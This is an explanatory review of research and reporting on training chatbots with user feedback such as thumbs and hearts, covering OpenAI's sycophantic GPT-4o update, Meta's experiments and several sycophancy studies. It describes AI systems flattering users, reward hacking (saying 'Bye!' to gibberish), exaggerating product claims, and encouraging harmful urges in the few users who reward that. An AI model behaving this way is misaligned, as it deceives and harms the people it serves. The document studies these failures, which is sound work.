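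Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the teams investigating the update found a single cause, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

It's hard to say how much the thumbs contributed, because OpenAI's reports don't give the weight of the new reward or describe a version of the update trained without it. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The new reward was added in April, so it can't have caused the sycophancy in the March version, although earlier updates may have used feedback in other ways.

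The March version then remained the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. They say ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer. The April update was live for only a few days, so these cases are evidence about ChatGPT's behaviour over a longer period and can't show what the thumbs reward did.

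### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions down to the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. It then ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the tests preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

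According to OpenAI, its A/B tests measure thumbs, users' choices between two responses, and patterns of use. Both the training and the test therefore used thumbs. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should get more of them, whatever people mean by them, so OpenAI couldn't use that count to detect whether the training had rewarded the wrong thing. The other two measures were more independent, but they don't record users' reasons either. Someone who enjoys being told their business idea is brilliant may choose the flattering response and come back the next day.

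OpenAI also had staff talk to the model at length and judge it against the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Some testers said the update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results.

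OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to weigh many unexplained approvals against the unease of a few experts. The experts were less representative of ChatGPT's users, but they judged by a known standard and could explain what bothered them. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

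### What OpenAI has said about feedback since

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. On training, its first report promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The post doesn't explain the change or say whether thumbs ratings still feed into a reward.

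The same post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But if the employees' account is right, HH did well on daily return. Tracking return over a longer period might identify users who tire of flattery after a few weeks, but it would not identify those who keep returning because of it.

OpenAI still wants to train on users' clicks. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They report that Altman thinks the company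 has dealt with the approach's worst effects and can now benefit from its main advantage, a large increase in use of the product.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's reports lack. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of the reward for predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also used a helpfulness reward, based on expert raters' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

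| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that these increases are small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the original version would get about 1,000 hearts and the other two about 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and for the larger one from about 19% to 37%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many of them.

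Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages are a poor way to describe these scores because only the differences between them have meaning. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time after a drop of 0.25 points, and about 52% of the time after a drop of 0.07 points. So the version with the strongest heart reward was somewhat less helpful than the original, and the middle version was barely distinguishable from it on this measure.

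The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though the length of responses hardly changed. When a user said thanks, the original version wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a response with a higher heart score wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be much of what people want.

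### How a heart became a goodbye

Han and colleagues noticed that people often give a heart as they finish a conversation. For example, a user might get the help they wanted, say thanks, and put a heart on the chatbot's farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

A classifier trained to predict hearts can be expected to use that pattern. Because hearts are so rare, doubling the chance of one adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to a response's score. But the farewell probably didn't cause many of those hearts, because the user was already pleased and about to leave when it came. During training, the chatbot can raise its score by adding a farewell, even though it can't bring about the situation that led to the hearts.

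With the highest weight, when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot answered "Bye!" and wished them well after every message. In another example, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. These farewells were most common when the user's message was unclear and the chatbot should have asked what they meant. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score through features that correlated with approval, without the improvement the score was meant to measure.

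Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues counted questions at the end of a response, such as "How can I help you further?", and users can do without many of those, so the loss may be smaller than it sounds. But a chatbot that had learned to end conversations would also be less likely to ask useful questions, such as how high the neighbour's fence is.

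Goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. Even if every added "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, raising the share of such responses from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Farewells without the word "bye" may have added more. The rest probably came from the warmer tone, and some of that warmth may be a real improvement for people who wanted company. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation makes no sense, so it is much easier to recognise as a mistake than an unwarranted compliment would be.

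The reward model also sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

### The case for hearts

Meta had good reasons to take hearts seriously. Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, related to long-term satisfaction, and unambiguous. They compared hearts and thumbs with retention, defined as whether a new user was still active in the second week. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

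This was a correlation, although the researchers controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day. People who like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the effect in the live test would have been tiny. The 28% increase raised the share of responses with hearts by 0.028 percentage points, which would improve the odds of retention by about 0.02% at the rate Han and colleagues estimated.

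The reward model scored a response that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful, because a company could reject a version that users were going to dislike without first trying it on them.

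However, a reward model can predict clicks accurately without having learned why people click. If people give hearts to farewells, a model that scores farewells highly will predict hearts well, and a live test that counts hearts will confirm its predictions. In the experiment, the reward model gave its highest average score to the version trained with the largest weight, and users did give that version the most hearts. The reward model's predictions were correct by this measure even though the chatbot was replying "Bye!" to gibberish.

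Meta also hadn't trained any of the ten earlier versions to get hearts. In those versions, farewells presumably came mostly where they belonged, so a heart was a reasonable sign of a satisfied user. Training on predicted hearts changed where the farewells appeared, which also changed how hearts related to satisfaction. The 0.95 correlation supports using the reward model to check versions developed for other reasons, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when the chatbot learns from the reward model directly.

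Some users evidently also gave hearts for accuracy, but the reward model learned little about accuracy from them. When Han and colleagues read responses that had received hearts, they found some factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. Yet the trained model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. A cheerful tone is easier for a model to detect than a true claim, and it goes with hearts in far more conversations.

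So hearts were unambiguous in only one respect. They were almost always positive, but that didn't show what users were being positive about.

### Four problems with predicted thumbs

A second Meta team, working on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided not to train directly on predictions of users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared responses by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict five things a user might do: continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback.

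The team found four reasons why predicted thumbs-up was unsuitable as a direct reward, although it looked promising at first. In a small study, comparing versions by predicted thumbs-up gave similar results to comparing them with the reward model trained on annotators' choices, and predicted thumbs-up scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12.

The first is delayed feedback. Because users tend to save the thumb for the final answer, the prediction favours long answers over clarifying questions.

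The timing of clicks also causes problems at the end of a conversation. Users typically give a thumbs-up as they leave, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. *CharacterFlywheel* compares the resulting bias toward these phrases to ChatGPT's sycophancy, but it is closer to what Han and colleagues found with hearts, because wishing someone good night is harmless in itself and needn't involve agreeing with anything false.

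Third, the ratio of positive to negative clicks varies greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of the thumbs in role-play are positive, compared with 60% for images. A reward model can then predict many thumbs correctly by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning which of two responses is better, so its accuracy overstates how well it judges responses. A chatbot trained with that reward model might also raise its score by making an ordinary chat sound more romantic.

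Finally, the user's mood in earlier turns carried over into the scores. A delighted user may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre last response, and an angry one may withhold it from a good response.

Some of these problems concern the link between a click and a particular response, and another concerns the mix of conversations. All of them can occur even when users have good judgment. If people knew exactly what they liked and clicked only when they meant it, the reward model could still learn to give higher scores to farewells and long answers.

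### Version 12 and the role that thumbs kept

*CharacterFlywheel* measures engagement by breadth (how regularly people use the product) and depth (how much its users use it). Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved on the one before. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%.

On users' conversations, the reward models had scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% that was normal for a successful release. On conversations with internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scored highly but unreliably. It now treats a large gap between the two figures, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

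Version 12 is weak evidence about thumbs in particular, because *CharacterFlywheel* attributes its failure to overfitting, which can also happen with a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. Version 12's unusual number of emoji can't be the whole explanation, because version 11 also used an unusual number and increased depth by 18.2%.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that clicks may not explain every change in style. The researchers removed all emoji from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The chatbot was imitating earlier turns of the conversation, and training amplified this imitation. This doubt applies less to Han and colleagues' experiment because their three versions had the same training apart from the weight on hearts.

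After version 12, the team kept two of its predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, but gave them a smaller role in a method called rejection sampling. For each prompt, an existing model generates several responses. Reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The team uses the two predictions as additional scores in that ranking, but not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

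This limits the damage because the predictions can only choose among responses that a model has already written. Han and colleagues also selected the best of several responses, but they repeated the process for roughly 10,000 steps and kept updating the chatbot on the winners. If a "bye" won at one step, the chatbot became more likely to offer one at the next. *CharacterFlywheel* rebuilds its collection of examples only once per version. The next three versions improved engagement again, but the team had also adopted the limit on win rates and changed its annotation guidelines, so we can't tell how much the smaller role for thumbs helped.

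### Comparing the three cases

The three projects used similar clicks, but the main ambiguity wasn't the same in each. This table lists what the evidence suggests about the criterion that users judged by, the object they were rating, and the purpose of the click:

| Project | Criterion | Object | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Probably a mixture of quality and agreeableness | Counted as the response, with no published check | Unknown |
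| Meta's hearts | Mostly warmth, sometimes apparent accuracy | Often the conversation that was ending | Often to say thanks or goodbye |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Quality, mixed with the user's mood | Often earlier turns as well as the last response | Sometimes to end on a friendly note |

The entries for GPT-4o are the least certain. OpenAI reported what the model did after training, but published no analysis of which responses had received thumbs-up or why. Its account is consistent with users clicking because they agreed, because they felt supported, or because they actually prefer flattery. Meta's researchers looked at where in a conversation the clicks occurred, so they have direct evidence for their claims about the clicks' object and purpose, although they didn't ask users what they meant either.

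Training on hearts made a Meta chatbot end conversations early, whereas the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep users talking. The effect of user approval on a chatbot therefore depends on when a product's users tend to click and on the other rewards in the mixture. One of *CharacterFlywheel*'s two remaining predictions, that the user will continue the conversation, would directly penalise the goodbyes that earned hearts.

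If the main confusion is about what users are rating, a company can reduce it by showing them two responses to the same message and asking which is better. That wouldn't help if users are judging by a criterion the company didn't intend. OpenAI seems to have tried this kind of comparison. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post that takes its title from the article by Schechner and colleagues, quotes a passage about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The company relied heavily on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them, and engineers kept relying on the method despite warnings from some staff.

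If that is right, GPT-4o became sycophantic even though much of its feedback came from comparisons in which it was clear what was being judged. This suggests that the criterion people used to judge responses was a large part of OpenAI's problem, whereas clearer comparisons might have removed most of the goodbyes from Meta's model.

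## Is the problem ambiguity, or do people prefer the wrong answers?

A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may simply like flattery. In that case the click is clear, and the problem is what people want. GPT-4o's reported training on users' choices between two responses fits this explanation fairly well. If it is right, clearer buttons would only record the same preference more accurately.

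### Four reasons for one thumbs-up

"People like it" can describe three situations, and ambiguity is a fourth case to distinguish from them. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to letter B, which accuses the neighbour of breaking the law, but the fence is legal.

| Why the user clicked | What would reveal it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The click meant something else, such as thanks | Ask separately about the writing, the claim and the help | Clearer questions or separate buttons |
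| The user likes the letter now and will regret it | Ask again after the user has sent it and seen the result | Later ratings, or showing raters the likely outcome first |
| The user can't tell that the claim is wrong | Explain the council's rules and ask again | Fact-checking, or raters with the relevant knowledge |
| The user has different values, and wants a fierce letter even if the fence is legal | The approval survives all three tests | A decision about whose values the chatbot should follow |

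The second and third cases overlap, since people often regret a choice because they were misinformed. But when the user clicked, anyone could have looked up the council's rules, while the neighbour's reaction couldn't yet be known. A user who never learns the rules may also never regret the choice.

The tests aren't perfect. A user who has just heard that the fence is legal may withdraw the thumbs-up to look reasonable, even though they would have sent the letter anyway. One thumbs-up can also belong to several cases at once.

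### Do raters reward agreement when the user is wrong?

Much of the argument about flattery goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. The paper estimated that no single feature changed the chance that a crowdworker would choose a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, but crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses.

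In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply explained the mistake and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers hadn't written the prompts, so most presumably had no belief of their own to defend. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. That looks like the third case, in which raters can't tell what is wrong. The task was hard because they couldn't look anything up and each false reply was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

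The first experiment left open whether raters favour agreement more when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took up that question at Meta. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response went along with it. The gap below is how often raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

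| User's claim | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by people in five countries, designed to capture differences in values. Its raters' preference for agreement is mostly weak. In all three datasets, raters preferred agreement with valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually right. Arena is the exception. People there vote on answers to their own questions, and those who made an invalid moral claim clearly favoured the response that supported it.

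Arena's voters may have been defending their side in real disputes, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing a user. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. But the datasets also differ in their models, instructions and topics, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. And a language model labeled which moral claims were invalid, so some of the 23-point gap may reflect voters whose moral views differ from those labels.

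Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that sensible raters can produce a sycophantic chatbot. If most users' claims in the data are valid, raters will rightly prefer responses that agree, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. The remedy is to include enough conversations in which the user is wrong, since the raters' preferences are sound and their ratings are already clear enough.

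### Ratings of a chatbot that takes the user's side

Preference data can't show how agreement affects the person receiving it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (first released in October 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026).

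In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum's users. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

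After the live chat, people whose chatbot had taken their side felt about 25% more in the right, or one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who received the supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

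Yet across the experiments, people rated the supportive responses 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and rated their own likelihood of returning to it about 13% higher. Neither making the reply less warm nor telling people that an AI had written it weakened its effect on their judgment.

Cheng and colleagues asked about quality directly, and participants still rated the supportive responses higher, which counts against ambiguity as the whole explanation. Participants often called the supportive chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", as if they hadn't noticed that it was taking their side. That points to the third case. However, the researchers collected the ratings straight after the conversation, so the ratings don't show who regretted anything later. Also, no one outside the real conflicts judged who was at fault, so some participants who felt they were in the right may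 have been correct.

The comparison was also between an approving chatbot and a disapproving one, with no neutral chatbot. Some of the difference in ratings could come from people feeling hurt when told they behaved badly.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a chatbot that affirmed their views or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. People rated the affirming chatbot higher for emotional support, for recognising their strengths and for giving them certainty. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly.

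People can separate comfort from useful advice when asked about each. "Quality" can include both, which may be why Cheng and colleagues found a difference in quality ratings. In another study, by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, then chose one to continue with. The affirming one was chosen by 54.6%. These people were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. A company that took the majority's choice as a vote for better advice would have misread it, so the problem in this case is ambiguity.

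Accuracy alone may not earn good ratings either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time on a factual test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others used one to get feedback on emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

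These participants had little chance to notice accuracy, so their ratings are weak evidence that people prefer wrong answers. They were discussing topics with no agreed right answer, such as a four-day working week, or polishing a complaint about headphones. They may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them, in which case a company could keep it accurate and make it more tactful. The two flattering versions also scored no better than the default, although with about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could easily have missed a small advantage.

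### What Claude's users rated highly

Those experiments used questionnaires. *Who's in Charge?* has evidence from actual thumbs, in 563,612 rated interactions with Claude between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The researchers used a Claude model to look for three ways in which a conversation could mislead or override the user:

- It could distort beliefs, for example if Claude confirms a user's suspicion that relatives are spying on them.
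- It could distort value judgments, if the user leaves it to Claude to decide who is a good person or who is at fault.
- It could distort actions, if the user hands over personal decisions or sends messages that Claude has scripted word for word.

Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these got a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, the rate was well below average when users had acted on distorted advice or value judgments, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

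The second and third cases seem neatly separated, partly because of how the categories were defined. People who had sent one of Claude's messages to a partner or relative wrote things like "it wasn't me", while those who had adopted a false belief wrote "you've opened my eyes" and mostly showed no regret. But the signs used to identify distorted actions and value judgments often included regret, so a user who sent a scripted message and remained happy with it could easily go uncounted. The signs of a false belief included enthusiastic agreement. This difference helps explain why the regretful users gave fewer thumbs-up than the enthusiastic ones.

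The finding about false beliefs still matters for training. Users mostly give a thumbs-up to conversations involving such beliefs, so a company can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to find them.

*Who's in Charge?* acknowledges two other limits. The researchers compared ratings of whole conversations, so they can't tell whether a user approved of the harmful part or of other help in a fifty-turn conversation. They also couldn't compare each response with other answers the same user could have received at the same point. A user with a conspiracy theory might also have given a thumbs-up to a kind, sceptical answer. Some topics could attract more generous raters, but this is a less likely explanation because the pattern was consistent across topics.

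These conversations are rare. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million, 0.076% showed severe potential to distort beliefs. Users' thumbs also don't determine everything a company's models learn. Claude's users appeared to favor distorting answers, but Anthropic's preference model (its name for a reward model) didn't. The researchers had a Claude model invent 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a distorting answer. They then generated 32 responses to each and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting responses this way didn't substantially raise or lower the share that supported a distortion.

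### Users who know what they are choosing

In one of those invented conversations, a user who has a report due and laundry to do, and hasn't eaten lunch by one in the afternoon, asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One response tells them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first response higher, and the researchers class that response as supporting disempowerment.

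Many tired people would choose the first response and still be glad of it the next day. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, the company understands what the click means but disagrees with the user about what a chatbot should do.

Other users openly defend agreement. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, some participants complained of a "yes man", while others valued the affirmation, often because they had few people to support them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9% of the discussions raised serious concerns, such as the risk of reinforcing bad decisions, but some users compared ChatGPT's validation to an accepted technique in psychotherapy.

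More data can't settle a disagreement about values, though it can show how large the disagreement is. A company could let users choose a more supportive style, or decide not to offer some kinds of support because they do too much harm. The company can often give people what they value without misinforming them. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to take their side in a dispute with a neighbour may not want it to invent a planning rule.

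### Would lasting satisfaction be enough?

A company might answer that it doesn't need to sort clicks into cases. If people who give a thumbs-up are still satisfied a month later, the click is a useful measure, even if half of the users only meant to say thanks. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with users staying. This is a good argument for comparing chatbots that nobody has trained on the clicks, because the meaning of each click matters much less if the total reliably identifies the better product.

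Training can break the link, however. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from a simulated customer. For one version, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, the customer first found out whether the product met their needs. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
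|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both assistants at first, but the version trained on immediate ratings tended to exaggerate. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models had 8K resolution, when none did. People who gave the other version higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases, but Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the exaggerating one. A company that had checked the ratings before training wouldn't have known that they would be close to useless for judging the exaggerating version.

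The simulated outcomes helped because the assistant's sales talk couldn't change them. When customers rate a conversation immediately, they are partly rating a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can raise that forecast by exaggerating. Exaggerating doesn't help if the customer checks the television before rating. The experiment made people unusually dependent on the assistant, since they couldn't see the products' features themselves. Immediate ratings should be more reliable in conversations where users can check the answer.

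A strong overall correlation between thumbs and lasting satisfaction can also hide a small group of users for whom the two disagree. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and a few of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Thumbs and lasting satisfaction could still agree for the other 98%, so the overall correlation would look strong. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such targeting is possible but doesn't measure how common it would be.

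Measuring the link again after every round of training would catch some of these failures, provided the company also looked at small groups of users. It would work best for the second case, where people come to regret what they liked. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should also help in that case.

But some users stay satisfied because they never find out what went wrong. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to consult one of three chatbots every other day for three weeks or to a group without one. The affirming chatbot kept getting higher helpfulness ratings than the other two, and its users felt increasingly understood by it. They also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot.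 To detect this kind of harm, or a false belief that a user is happy with, a company has to measure something other than the user's opinion of the chatbot.

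## How can one tell what clicks measured, and keep the meanings apart?

A company that can't go back and ask raters what they meant by millions of old clicks can still compare the responses they chose with the ones they passed over and look for recurring differences. If raters mostly pick the letter that accuses the neighbour, even when the other response is better written, that is a clue to what they were judging by.

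### Finding what the chosen responses have in common

Researchers have often tested a specific hypothesis, such as that raters like long answers. This misses anything nobody thought to test for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a hypothesis in advance.

They first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but no person could read it. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four at a time. This limit tends to make the features match differences that people would recognise, such as one response having emoji and the other none.

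Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of it. Another model uses the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if those judgments don't correlate with the network's. They bring in the votes only at the last step, to estimate how each feature changes a response's chance of winning:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bz + cd)))

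Here z is the amount of the feature in response A minus the amount in response B, d is the difference in their word counts, and a, b and c are numbers the researchers fit to the votes. A positive b means raters tended to choose responses with the feature, after allowing for length.

The features capture a good part of what anyone can predict from the text. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, they averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same votes.

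Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with one right answer, such as maths problems. This table has some of the features from five of them, with the change in a response's predicted chance of winning in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
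| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit comments | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

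*What's In My Human Feedback?* also found opposite preferences for the same feature. Jokes and informality helped a response on Reddit but hurt it with the paid raters behind Anthropic's data and PRISM. The paid raters may have had a different sense of humour, but they had also been asked to pick the more helpful response, and a joke does poorly by that standard. Developers often combine such datasets. In the combined data, jokes would go with approval in some conversations and disapproval in others, and a reward model trained on it would have no information that the raters had different tasks.

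Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and found that one response had usually declined a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content, which voters overwhelmingly preferred. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of a standard test rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with the swapped ones, without a significant loss on the other parts. Guessing would have scored 25%, so training on the original labels had made the model score unsafe answers higher. Even with the swapped labels, the model got more than half of the safety items wrong.

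Most of the voters probably did want an answer to their request, so swapping the labels didn't recover what they meant. The method found the votes that needed a decision, and the researchers then made a value judgment by overruling the voters.

The sustainability result shows the risk of inferring raters' motives from the features alone. Judging from the pairs, the raters apparently marked down sustainability because the users hadn't asked about it. An analyst could easily have mistaken this for a dislike of environmentalism, though 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could likewise penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

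Votes can't show a preference about something that doesn't vary among the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 different models, and those responses differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its responses differ more in content. If a company shows users only finished letters that call the fence illegal, the votes can't show whether anyone wanted the claim checked, however many it collects. The company could discover this lack of variation before paying for any ratings, because the method's first two steps don't use the votes.

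The features can also help with differences between raters. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for that feature, using up to 16 of a rater's conversations, improved predictions of the rater's other choices by about one point on a 100-point scale. The gain is small, but personalising one feature is safer than personalising everything, because the company can adapt the layout of answers without also adapting their politics.

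### Starting from a list of traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, offer a tool that usually starts from a prepared list of traits, such as "more confident" or "more polite". For each pair, a language model picks the response that shows more of a trait, and the tool compares those picks with the human choices. It then combines how often the trait distinguishes the responses with how often raters favoured it:

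strength = (share of pairs where one response shows more of the trait) × (2p − 1)

where p is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose the response with more of the trait. If one response is clearly wordier in 80% of pairs, and raters choose it in 60% of those, the strength is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Wordiness scored the same in 10,000 Arena comparisons. Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10, while admitting uncertainty scored −0.05. The correctness score depends on what the language model rated as correct, so it can't show that voters checked anything.

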